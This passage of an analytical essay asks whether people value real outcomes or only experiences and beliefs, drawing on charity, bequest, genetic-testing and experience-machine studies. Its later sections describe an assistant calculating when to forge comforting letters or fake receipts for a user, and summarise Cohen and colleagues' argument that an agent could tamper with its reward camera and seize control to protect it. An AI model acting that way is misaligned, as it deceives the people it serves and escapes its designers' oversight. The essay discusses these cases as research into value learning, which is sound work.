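An experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, which Crumpler and Grossman describe, suggests that giving depends partly on how it seems to the giver. Some participants started with $18 and their charity with $2, while others started with $15 and the charity with $5. When the experimenters presented these only as starting amounts, the larger sum for the charity didn't reduce gifts. When they said that everyone had started with $20 and paid a tax to the charity, the larger sum reduced gifts by the full $3. Because the payoffs were the same under both descriptions, concern for the charity's income can't explain the change, but satisfaction from feeling that one has contributed can. So could a difference in how well people understood the two descriptions.

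### How much of giving is warm glow?

Experimenters usually measure the mixture of altruism and enjoyment of giving by crowd-out. They take a dollar from the participant, add it to the charity's income, and see how much less she gives. A pure altruist gives a dollar less, because she still wants the charity to receive the same total. This is complete, or 100 per cent, crowd-out. Someone who also enjoys giving cuts her gift by less.

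Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that a single measurement of this kind can't reveal the mixture. They use a standard utility function, in which $x$ is the money a person keeps, $\lambda$ is the weight on the charity's total and $\mu$ is the weight on her own gift:

$$U = (1 - \lambda - \mu)\ln x + \lambda \ln G + \mu \ln g$$

Suppose she has $40, others have given $10, and crowd-out is 80 per cent. This fits a person with $\lambda = 0.40$ and $\mu = 0.10$, who cares mostly about the charity. It also fits a person with $\lambda = \mu = 0.35$, and one with $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.80$, who doesn't care about the charity at all. Infinitely many other pairs also fit.

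Measuring crowd-out again at a different level of giving by others tells them apart. With the first pair of weights, the person gives $16.43 when others have given $10. When others have given $40, she gives $10.81 and crowd-out is only 46 per cent. Her gift now depends more on warm glow, because another dollar adds less to the $\lambda$ term when the charity already has plenty. The person who gives only for the glow has a crowd-out of 80 per cent at both levels.

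Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues created a separate charity for each participant so that they could control what others gave. They paired each participant with a child whose house had suffered serious fire damage. The American Red Cross bought books for the child with the participant's gift and a fixed sum from a foundation, and nobody else was giving the child books. Each participant decided how much to give under six different budgets.

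In their 2014 working paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found that crowd-out was essentially complete, at 97 per cent, when the foundation gave little, but only 82 per cent when it gave a lot. They estimated that the average weight on warm glow was less than one-twentieth of the weight on the child's books. They also found that nine per cent of participants gave only for the warm glow, while the rest were divided about equally between pure altruists and people with both motives. They don't claim that altruism drives giving to every kind of charity.

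The results contradict those of Crumpler and Grossman less than they first appear to. When a gift can't change the total, any reason to give has to come from warm glow, even if warm glow is a small part of what the person cares about. Something similar may happen with large charities. Field studies cited by Crumpler and Grossman find that a dollar of government spending displaces between half a cent and 35 cents of private donations, far less than in most laboratory experiments. Ribar and Wilhelm suggest that this is because one donor among very many can leave the charity's total to the others, so warm glow accounts for most of the remaining motive to give.

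Two learners might therefore draw opposite conclusions about Ana even though her preferences never changed. One who watched her give to the Red Cross might conclude that she wanted the good feeling of giving, and one who watched her buy medicine for her brother might conclude that she cared about the outcome.

Economists distinguish altruism from warm glow, the enjoyment of giving itself. The experiment is good evidence against the view that people give mainly for warm glow, but it doesn't show whether they value the outcome or the experience of believing it happened. If a participant trusts the Red Cross, a reward for the child having books and a reward for believing that the child has them predict the same gift under all six budgets.

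### Money for after death

People can't learn how their bequests turn out, so bequests resemble the experiments without feedback. Many people die with a good deal of money, but that doesn't show they meant to leave it. They don't know when they will die or how much care they will need first, so even someone who saves only for her own old age will leave money behind if she dies early. De Nardi, French and Jones, in *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2010), found that the risk of living long and facing high medical costs explains much of why elderly Americans spend their savings so slowly.

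Lockwood tried to separate the two motives in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (2018) by looking at insurance as well as saving. Suppose a retiree has $100,000 and a one in four chance of needing care that costs that much. Insurance at a fair price costs her $25,000 and leaves her $75,000 to spend. That is a good deal if she cares only about her own life. If she would be happy for her children to have whatever she doesn't need, she gives up less by keeping the whole $100,000 in reserve, because they inherit it if she never needs care. Most American retirees buy neither long-term care insurance nor annuities, which pay an income for life. Lockwood found that models in which people care only about their own consumption fit this behaviour badly, while models that include a wish to leave money fit it well.

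Some people may avoid insurance because it is expensive, they distrust insurers or they expect the state to pay for their care, so the estimate depends on how well the model accounts for these reasons. If the estimate is right, it counts against the idea that the saver is motivated by something she will experience after her children inherit, since she will experience nothing then. This case has the same difficulty as Ana's will, because people build up their bequests over decades and can enjoy the prospect all that time.

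### Choosing not to know

If people care only about outcomes, they should have no reason to avoid free information they can act on. Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, is a severe test of this. Each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of having the gene. A genetic test predicts the disease with near certainty, and the result matters for decisions such as when to retire.

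Few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test before they have symptoms, though testing becomes more common as their risk rises. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that untested people were too optimistic about their health. They made decisions such as when to retire much as if they didn't carry the gene, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. The researchers explain this with a model in which people enjoy expecting a good future and choose their beliefs partly for that reason, even though it leads to somewhat worse decisions.

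This is evidence for a reward that depends on beliefs but isn't proportional to them, because a proportional reward gives no reason to avoid news. It is hard to explain with a reward that depends only on what happens to the person's health and work. Some people may have refused for other reasons, such as fear of losing insurance or a wish to protect relatives from learning their own risk. The study also doesn't show whether people value outcomes too, since someone who dreads a diagnosis may still care very much about being well.

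Some people also avoid learning how their actions affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked 19 people to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. The equal split was chosen by 74 per cent. In a second version, 32 people chose between $6 and $5 for themselves without knowing which option gave the stranger $1 and which gave $5. Both arrangements were equally likely. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent didn't. Among those whose payoffs matched the first version, only about 38 per cent chose the equal split.

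Suppose a participant values a dollar for the stranger at 50 cents. If she knows that their interests conflict, she prefers the equal split, which is worth $5 + 2.5 = 7.5$ to her, to the $6 option, which is worth $6 + 0.5 = 6.5$. If she stays ignorant, she takes the $6 and the stranger gets $3 on average, which is worth 7.5 to her in total. If she clicks to learn the payoffs, she gets 7.5 when their interests conflict and $6 + 2.5 = 8.5$ when they don't, an average of 8, so she should click. The same is true of anyone who values the stranger's dollar at more than 25 cents, which includes everyone who prefers the equal split when they know the payoffs.

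Someone whose reward is proportional to how well she believes the stranger has done would make the same choice, by the law of iterated expectations. So a person who shares when she knows the facts, but prefers not to know them, must want something else. She may want to think of herself as fair, or to avoid the discomfort of knowingly taking four dollars from someone. If she doesn't know the facts, she can keep the money and still satisfy either wish.

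These were small samples, but the pattern has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everybody had the information. Not everyone who stays ignorant is protecting a feeling. A quarter of the participants in Dana and colleagues' first version took the $6 anyway, so the information was of no use to them. Others may not have bothered to click. The fall in sharing is better evidence than the rate of avoidance, because it comes from people who would have shared if they had known.

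### Company from a program

Many people can now choose an imitation of something they value, such as an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once. De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and that much of the effect came from feeling heard.

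Users generally know that they are talking to a program, so their choice is more like Ana's mood-lifting drug than the forged letter. A user who knows there is no friend can't get the belief that a friend cares about her, but she may still get the feeling of company. Time and money spent on companions are therefore evidence that users give some weight to felt pleasure, but not evidence that they give weight to beliefs. Users may also want conversation practice or entertainment, in which case the companion isn't a substitute for anything.

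We can't tell what such users would give up for a real friend without knowing what options they had. In the mixed reward, someone chooses the imitation over the real thing when the effort and risk she avoids outweigh the value she places on the outcome. If effort and risk of rejection come to 0.5 for a friendship and 0.1 for the program, and both feel equally good, choosing the program implies a weight on the outcome below 0.4. But if no friendship was on offer, the choice shows only that she preferred the program to being alone, as someone with a weight of 0.8 might too. Common Sense Media found that 80 per cent of the teenagers who used companions still spent more time with real friends. That doesn't show that they value a friendship being real, since friends may just be more fun.

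Loneliness studies that assign people to a chatbot don't show what people would choose. A more informative experiment would offer people a choice between a real friend and a program that felt equally good, at prices the experimenter could vary, but it is hard to see how anyone could arrange to offer a real friend.

### What a mixed reward has to include

No reward based only on outcomes or only on experiences explains all these choices. People pay for gifts that change nothing and avoid facts they could use, which a reward for outcomes alone doesn't fully explain. Many also help when they won't learn the result or could easily leave, which is hard to explain if they only want the pleasure of good news or relief from distress.

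The mixed reward with one weight, $w$, is also too simple. Crumpler and Grossman's students apparently valued their own act of giving, which is neither the charity's income nor a belief about it. To explain the Huntington's and wilful-ignorance results, the reward must be a curved function of beliefs or include beliefs about oneself. The weights may also differ between people, as they did among the donors who bought books, and curvature can make the same person look more or less altruistic as circumstances change.

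More measurements of the same kind would improve the estimates of most of these terms, but not of $w$. The twenty-to-one ratio in the working paper compares the child's books with the donor's warm glow. A system that gave on the donors' behalf would buy the books if the donors cared about the child, but if they cared about believing they had helped, it could save the money and send them convincing fake receipts.

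## Does asking people about hypothetical cases settle it?

Experimenters can't offer Ana a false life that she would never see through, but they can ask whether she would accept one. Philosophers have asked each other such questions for fifty years, and since about 2010 some have also surveyed students and online workers.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a tank where electrodes stimulate the user's brain, so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library based on other people's lives. In the 1974 version, she comes out every two years to choose her experiences for the next two. In Nozick's 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of her life.

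This is a separating choice because the user knows before plugging in that the machine will make her experiences false. Unlike the forged letter or the mood-lifting drug, the machine supplies sensations, pleasure and beliefs together. Someone who cares only about some mixture of these should plug in if the machine gives her more of them than real life would.

Nozick says the user has to forget that she entered the machine, because realising that it had produced her pleasures would spoil them. A reward that depends on her beliefs also requires her to forget, as it did with Ana's forged letter.

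Nozick expects most people to refuse and concludes that something besides experience matters to them. He suggests that they want to do things, not only experience doing them, and that they want to be a certain sort of person. He also considers the reply that people want only the feeling of being connected to reality, and points out that the machine could provide that feeling too.

How much a refusal shows depends on how good the person's real life is. In the mixed reward, let her real life score $q$ on both parts, since experiences match the facts there, and let life in the machine score 1 for experiences and 0 for outcomes. Real life is then worth $wq + (1-w)q = q$ and the machine is worth $1 - w$, so she refuses whenever

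$$w > 1 - q$$

If her real life scores 0.6, she refuses to plug in when her weight on outcomes is above 0.4. If it scores 0.1, she refuses only when the weight is above 0.9. So plugging in doesn't show that someone cares only about experiences, because a miserable person might plug in even if she cared a good deal about outcomes.

### Other reasons to refuse

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave 79 first-year students Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment. Sixty-six of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Nozick expected a majority to do so, but the students may have had different reasons from his.

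Some students may have refused because they doubted the machine would work as described. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 34 per cent of those who refused, about 22 students, seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Even if all of them would otherwise have plugged in, 44 of the 79 students (56 per cent) would still have refused. So distrust could explain much of the majority, though probably not all of it. These figures rely on the reasons the students wrote down, and Weijers warns that people may not know their real reasons.

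Others may have preferred to leave things as they were, which psychologists call status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that this best explains why people refuse. He cites experiments in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other for free. Only about 10 per cent did. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four of the classic survey questions on status quo bias with about 300 people in each of two experiments, and found strong support for the bias in three of them.

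People may also refuse the machine because others depend on them. Nozick tries to rule this out by supposing that everyone else can plug in too, but some of Weijers's students still wrote that they had responsibilities. Löhr (2019), who surveyed philosophers as well as laypeople, got answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son." These answers are useful to a learner, even though they don't address the philosopher's question of what makes a life good for the person who lives it. If Ana refused the machine because nobody else would pay for her brother's medicine, she would be giving up a life in which she believed he was well. Nozick's supposition removes cases like this, which are some of the best evidence a learner could hope for.

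Finally, the thought of floating in a tank may be unpleasant enough to put people off. Nozick asks what a few moments of distress are compared with a lifetime of bliss, but the Encyclopedia notes that people also avoid the dentist. This is again the reward on satisfaction at the moment of choice, and rewording the question cannot remove it, because respondents have to think about the machine to answer.

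### Rewriting the scenario

Felipe De Brigard (2010) tried to test for status quo bias by reversing the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. In the wording that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, someone else should have been in the machine, and you can return to your real life or stay connected and forget the conversation. De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

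Weijers tried to remove several biases at once by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Boris must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he will forget having chosen. Respondents said which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

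*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) describes later surveys in which people imagined that they had already tried the machine and found life in it vastly more enjoyable. In one version, all their family and friends had accepted places in their own machines.

| Version | Respondents | Chose reality | What it tries to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 79 | 84% | |
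| Already in the machine, real life not described (De Brigard) | 24 | 54% | Pull of the status quo |
| Already in the machine, really a prisoner (De Brigard) | 24 | 13% | Pull of the status quo |
| Already in the machine, really a rich artist (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% | Pull of the status quo |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 45% | Status quo, distrust and personal ties |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 90% | The machine's extra pleasure |
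| A machine one has already tried (Weijers) | 140 | 58% | Distrust |
| The same, with family and friends in machines (Weijers) | 101 | 32% | Ties to real people |

If people valued reality above everything else, the share choosing it would stay high in every row. It falls by 30 points or more when they imagine they are already in the machine, so a preference for the status quo probably affects their answers. But the samples are small, and the difference between De Brigard's first group and the one offered Monaco is a single student.

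Basil Smith (2011) objected that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by leaving the machine. In one version of Smith's own survey, which emphasised that returning to reality meant starting life again, 71 per cent chose to stay. Wanting to keep one's friends is hardly an irrational attachment to the status quo. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, accepts that either explanation fits De Brigard's results and his own. But a preference for keeping simulated friends is odd evidence that people value outcomes, since those friends exist only in the person's experience.

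Asking about Boris raises different problems. Weijers reasons that people judge more rationally when they have less at stake. But their stake includes whatever they care about, and Ana might well recommend the machine to a stranger and refuse it herself because of her brother. The question is also about what is best for Boris, and people don't always choose what is best for them.

Boris's machine also gives him much more pleasure. Rowland points out that someone could value both pleasure and reality and still choose the machine for him, because $w$ was below the threshold. De Brigard's prison result can be explained the same way. Once Rowland made the two lives equally happy, only eight people chose the machine, and seven of them gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

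When both lives are equally happy, any positive weight on outcomes is enough to favour reality, so we can learn almost nothing from Rowland's result about how large that weight is. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call this the freebie problem, because people can choose reality without giving up any happiness. Even someone nearly certain that only experiences matter might choose it in case she is wrong. A learner using the softmax formula with $\beta = 1$ would conclude from 73 answers against 8 that reality was worth about $\ln(73/8) \approx 2.2$ units, but the same answers could come from people who always take the better option, however small the difference.

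The Encyclopedia makes a harsher criticism, that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This weakens the result, but perhaps less than the Encyclopedia suggests, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

The last two rows of the table seem to show that people refuse the machine because of their families and friends, and Weijers concludes that reality matters less than people do. For a learner, though, real people are part of the outcome. The machine in both versions offers enhanced copies of everyone the user loves, so someone who refuses it to keep the originals cares about more than her experiences. But sending her friends into machines also makes her real life lonelier, which lowers $q$ and would make the machine more attractive even to someone who cared only about experiences.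 The change between the two rows therefore fits both kinds of reward.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, which respondents might find less alien and so distrust less. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for a short version of Nozick's machine to 53 per cent for the pill. But the Encyclopedia argues that the pill poses a different question, because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. As with Ana's mood-lifting drug, acceptance of the pill can show only that people give some weight to experiences.

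These differences in wording matter because people answer different versions inconsistently. According to the Encyclopedia, Löhr found that philosophers' answers were inconsistent too, and only slightly less so than laypeople's. Philosophers were also no better at accepting the terms of the story. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople rejected part of it or imagined things that weren't in it.

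The dispute over what refusal means continues. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still uses the reversed scenario to argue that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain people's reluctance to plug in. He also discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

### Choosing something other than happiness

Economists have asked about less fanciful choices. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being. In one scenario, the choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed less sleep. The two answers usually agreed, but there were systematic reversals, in which people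 said they would choose the option they expected to make them less happy.

The reversals are evidence against the view that people choose only what they expect to make them happiest. Benjamin and colleagues found that, among people who predicted the same well-being, expected effects on sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain their choices.

This is weaker evidence that people value outcomes than it may seem. A sense of purpose is itself an experience. Family happiness is an outcome, but people who take a job that is good for their families expect to see the results, so their beliefs track the outcome. They would make the same choice if they were rewarded only for believing that their families are happy.

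The choices were also hypothetical. A later study by the same group, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), surveyed 561 American medical students about the hospital training posts they were applying for. It compared the trade-offs in their choices with those implied by the well-being they expected in each post. The trade-offs implied by expected life satisfaction were closer to the students' choices than those implied by expected feelings of happiness. That is further evidence against a reward on felt pleasure alone, but it is not evidence against a reward on beliefs, because judging that one's life is going well is a belief.

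### The same answers, opposite conclusions

A learner can use a survey answer as evidence about someone's reward only if it has a response model, an account of how preferences, errors and the framing of a question produce answers. The softmax formula is a response model with no term for the status quo, so a learner that used it would treat people's tendency to favour the status quo as part of what they value.

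Suppose instead that a share $b$ of people always answer in favour of leaving things as they are, and the rest answer according to their preferences. If a share $p$ of people prefer reality, the share who refuse Nozick's machine is

$$b + (1 - b)\,p$$

The learner needs a value for $b$, and the literature supports very different ones. In an earlier run of Weijers's survey, in 2011, 60 per cent of students chose the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in one, but only 48 per cent did when the story left out that history. If the history removes the bias completely, then $(1 - b) \times 0.60 = 0.48$, so $b$ is 0.2. The experiments with mugs and chocolate bars suggest a much higher value. If half the students would have preferred the item they didn't get, and only 10 per cent swapped, then $(1 - b) \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so $b$ is 0.8. Neither value is obviously right for a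 question about a whole life.

Suppose the learner compares two hypotheses, that 80 per cent of people prefer reality and that 20 per cent do. The table gives the share of people expected to refuse the machine under each hypothesis.

| | 80% prefer reality | 20% prefer reality |
|---|---|---|
| Bias rate 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Bias rate 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Weijers found that 66 students refused and 13 accepted. If the learner assumes a bias rate of 0.2, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by

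$$\left(\frac{0.84}{0.36}\right)^{66} \left(\frac{0.16}{0.64}\right)^{13} \approx 3 \times 10^{16}$$

If it assumes a rate of 0.8, the factor is

$$\left(\frac{0.96}{0.84}\right)^{66} \left(\frac{0.04}{0.16}\right)^{13} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

So the same 79 answers make the learner almost certain that most people prefer reality, or almost certain that most don't, depending on a number it had to assume.

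A more cautious learner could begin with even odds on the two bias rates as well as on the two hypotheses. The answers would rule out the combinations that predict 0.96 and 0.36, but the other two both predict 0.84, so the odds between the hypotheses would stay even no matter how many people answered.

### Choosing the questions

A learner that can choose its own questions can do better, as Amin and Singh's experimenter could by choosing environments. It can ask people to imagine that they are already in the machine. The bias now favours staying there, so the share who choose reality is $(1 - b)\,p$. The two combinations that both predicted 0.84 now predict 0.64 and 0.04. On average, the learner would need two to four answers to move from even odds to 20 to 1.

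The two questions also let us estimate the bias, since the first share minus the second equals $b$. Combining Weijers's 84 per cent with the 54 per cent from De Brigard's group who heard nothing about their real lives gives a bias rate of about 0.3, with 77 per cent of people preferring reality. Using the prison group instead gives a bias rate of 0.71, with fewer than half preferring reality, but that group is the wrong one to use because a prison cell is a much worse reality than the one Weijers's students were giving up. Even the first estimate is rough, because differences between the samples could account for some of the gap, as Weijers says of the comparison with the prison group.

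The reversed question works only for a bias that changes direction with the status quo. Distrust of machines favours reality in both versions. Of Weijers's students, 28 per cent refused the machine and seemed to reject part of the story. Suppose the same share of people choose reality only because they distrust the machine. The estimate of the bias stays at 0.3, but the share of everyone else who prefer reality falls from 77 to 62 per cent. To measure the distrust, the learner would need a third question, perhaps about a machine that respondents had already tried. Each further bias would need another question, and observation alone can't show that every bias has been found.

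Once the learner had estimates of the biases, it could use other questions to measure $w$, the weight on outcomes. Rowland's version tests whether $w$ is above zero. Making the machine more and more enjoyable until someone switches would then give an estimate of $w$, as the gambles did for Ana.

The learner could also ask Ana about letters instead of the tank. It might ask whether she would start using a service that forged good news about her brother and, on another occasion, whether she would stop using one that she didn't remember signing up for. If she said no to the first and yes to the second, a preference for the status quo couldn't explain both answers, but she might still have answered as she thought a good sister should.

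## Can simplicity, evolution or psychology supply the missing evidence?

Ana may never face a choice that would show whether she values experiences or outcomes, and her answers to imaginary choices of this kind can mean several things. An assistant that has to act for her anyway must rely on its prior beliefs about which she values.

### How much hangs on the prior

Suppose the assistant can either send medicine or arrange a forged letter, but can't do both. With the numbers from the discussion of false beliefs, the medicine is worth 30 under either reward. The forgery is worth 45.7 if Ana's reward is on her beliefs, and nothing if it is on her brother's health. Let $q$ be the assistant's probability that her reward is experience-based. The forgery is then worth $45.7q$ on average, so an assistant that maximises expected reward forges whenever

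$$q > \frac{30}{45.7} \approx 0.656$$

As odds, the threshold is 1.9 to 1 in favour of experiences. An assistant that starts with even odds sends the medicine, and one that starts at 2 to 1 forges the letter. Everyday purchases don't change these odds, so after watching Ana for forty years, each assistant would make the same choice as it would have made at the start.

This assumes that being deceived doesn't matter in itself if Ana cares about outcomes. She may mind it, or the false news may lead her to neglect her brother. If deception reduces her outcome-based reward by $c$, the threshold becomes $(30 + c)/(45.7 + c)$, which is 0.79 when $c$ is 30.

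The penalty for deception matters even more if the assistant can combine medicine with a forged letter. Together they are worth 55.5 under the reward on beliefs and 30 under the outcome-based reward. If there is no penalty, adding the forgery is an improvement for any $q$ above zero. If the penalty is 30, the assistant adds the forgery when $q$ is above 0.54.

An assistant near the threshold has a good reason to find out more before it acts. At $q = 0.7$, forging is worth 32 on average. If the assistant could first learn which reward Ana has, it would expect to forge seven times in ten and send medicine the other three, for an average of 41. The information is therefore worth 9, nearly a third as much as the medicine. A single choice might provide enough information to change the assistant's decision. When Ana turned down her cousin's plan in an earlier example, her refusal was 3.7 times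 as likely under the outcome-based reward. That would cut the assistant's odds against that reward from 2.3 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1, and the assistant would send the medicine.

To compare 45.7 under one reward with 30 under another, the assistant needs both on the same scale. Money can serve as that scale, because Ana's ordinary purchases show how much she would pay for the medicine whichever reward she has. But her purchases reveal only the values of situations like those she has been in. The 45.7 is fairly reliable, because honest letters have often left her 85.7 per cent sure that her brother was well. Her purchases don't show how much she would lose by being deceived. If she would lose 300 instead of 30, the assistant would need to be 95 per cent sure before it forged anything.

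The experience-based reward is just as uncertain for experiences stronger than any Ana has had. Suppose the assistant could give her a new drug, and it valued the effect at 3,000 by extending a straight line from her past pleasures. It would choose the drug over the medicine if it thought there was slightly more than a 1 per cent chance that only experiences count.

### Which reward is simpler?

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Its mathematical form measures simplicity by description length. If a hypothesis takes $L$ bits to write down in some language, its prior probability is proportional to $2^{-L}$, so making it one bit shorter doubles that probability. Ana's assistant would therefore forge letters if the experience-based reward were a single bit shorter than the outcome-based one. If deception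 carried a penalty of 30, the experience-based reward would have to be two bits shorter for the assistant to forge them.

The experience-based reward can look simpler because it needs only one entry, felt pleasure, to cover everything a person does. If Ana buys medicine, saves for her children, calls an old friend and avoids news of a war, a list of outcomes needs an entry for each. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, agrees that if people valued things exactly in proportion to pleasure and pain, their values would be relatively easy to predict, but he doubts that they do.

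This saving is smaller than it looks, because to predict Ana's choices the assistant also has to know what pleases her. That requires another list, which includes her brother's recovery and her friend's voice. The list is now part of the account of her feelings instead of her reward. The assistant saves space only if it needs that account anyway, for instance to predict when she will smile.

A reward based on beliefs seems to take longer to describe than one based on outcomes. The natural way to describe Ana's belief that her brother is well is to describe his being well and add that she believes it. Describing the outcome-based reward requires only the first part.

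Which of these arguments holds depends on the concepts the learner already has. Suppose one assistant has learned mostly from hospital records. It has names for 1,024 facts about the world, including the brother's health, so specifying one takes 10 bits. Specifying that Ana believes the fact takes another 5 bits. The outcome-based reward is therefore 5 bits shorter and is favoured 32 to 1, so this assistant sends medicine.

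A second assistant has learned mostly from Ana's diary. It has names for 16 of her moods and convictions, including her confidence about her brother, so it can specify that confidence in 4 bits. It has no name for his health and has to describe it as whatever normally justifies her confidence, which takes another 10 bits. Its odds are therefore 1,024 to 1 in favour of the experience-based reward, so it forges letters. The two assistants may predict Ana's everyday behaviour equally well.

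The choice of language often matters less than this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, though the constant can be arbitrarily large. In ordinary prediction, enough data will outweigh it. Ana's everyday choices can't, but choices that separate the two rewards can do so fairly quickly. If each one provides 0.37 nats, as in the earlier example, the second assistant would need an average of about 27 to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the outcome-based reward.

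### Using Ana's own concepts

We could make the choice of language less arbitrary by using Ana's. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values are defined on the variables in their own models of the world. Most of these are latent variables, which a person infers rather than observes directly, such as trees or other people's happiness. He holds that his values depend on how these things really are, not on his estimates of them. For example, he values the happiness of people he will never meet. In Ana's model, her brother's health is presumably a basic item, and her belief about it is a more elaborate one. Her language therefore seems to favour the outcome-based reward.

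But Wentworth's evidence that he values the true state of things is introspective, and an assistant would have to work from behaviour, which depends only on a person's estimates. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures from possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When the pictures include a news report of mass graves, he ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that he wants mass killings to stay out of the news. The same mistake leads an assistant to forge Ana's letters, and the AI makes it because it attends to what he saw, even though it has no preference for experience-based rewards.

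A person's model may also contain things that don't exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Ana lights a candle every week so that her dead mother's ghost will be at peace. She may do this purely for her mother's sake, even though there is no ghost for the candles to help. But an assistant that knows this may be tempted to decide that what she wants is the belief that her mother is at peace, since that belief does exist. The more accurate the assistant's model of the world, the more often it will be tempted to reinterpret people's values in this way.

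Her brother's lungs don't raise this difficulty. Wentworth thinks some concepts, such as "tree", pick out patterns that even an alien would notice, because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. Illness is probably such a pattern. If so, most sensible assistants would have a short description of it, which is some reason to think the hospital assistant's language is more typical than the diary assistant's.

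### A signal and what it stands for

Artificial agents that learn their goals from a reward signal face a related ambiguity. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent whose designers send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them. The agent has to work out what satisfied them, and it may conclude that sending the reward did. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute that conclusion.

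*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, gives the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell which of these numbers its future rewards will match. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the hypothesis that rewards match the box the distal model and the hypothesis that they match what the camera sees the proximal model.

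The agent can test the distal model by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the model. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees. Cohen argues that a sufficiently capable agent would take over the world to protect the camera, if it could.

The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans far ahead and can experiment without losing much. The agent's prior also must not make the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one, because then the agent would never run the test.

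Cohen thinks that a chess program wouldn't satisfy this assumption. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet simulates a chess game and issues a reward when it determines that the program has won. A chess program has no other use for the concepts of planets and computers, so it would have to acquire them just to formulate the proximal model. An agent that does complicated work in the real world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so it can formulate the proximal model with little added complexity. The two assistants with different vocabularies differed in the same way.

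One interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adjust the proximal model to fit. If the designers cancel a reward by pressing a button, the adjusted model would say that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. This makes the proximal model slightly longer but doesn't change the distal model. Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether enough of these complications could make an agent disregard the proximal model.

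Something similar could work for Ana. Suppose she refuses a forged letter, then a doctored photograph, then a phone call from an actor. A reward on her later beliefs gets longer with each refusal, because each one requires a new exception. A reward on her satisfaction at the moment of choice needs no exceptions, but it starts out longer because its definition includes the outcome-based reward it copies.

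Cohen's experiment has no equivalent in Ana's case. The agent receives a reward whatever the camera sees, so covering the camera always gives a result that favours the proximal model. Secretly forging one of Ana's letters would give the assistant no evidence, and her choice about a forgery she knew of could favour either reward. The ambiguity in Cohen's example is therefore not evidence that people want experiences.

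Cohen notes that a learner that infers goals from human behaviour faces a further ambiguity, because it sees people's actions only as records on a machine. It might conclude that people act to bring about good things in their lives, or that they act so that the machine will contain records of human-like actions. He thinks the second, proximal hypothesis may be easier to dismiss in advance than the one about the camera.

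### Preferences or mistakes

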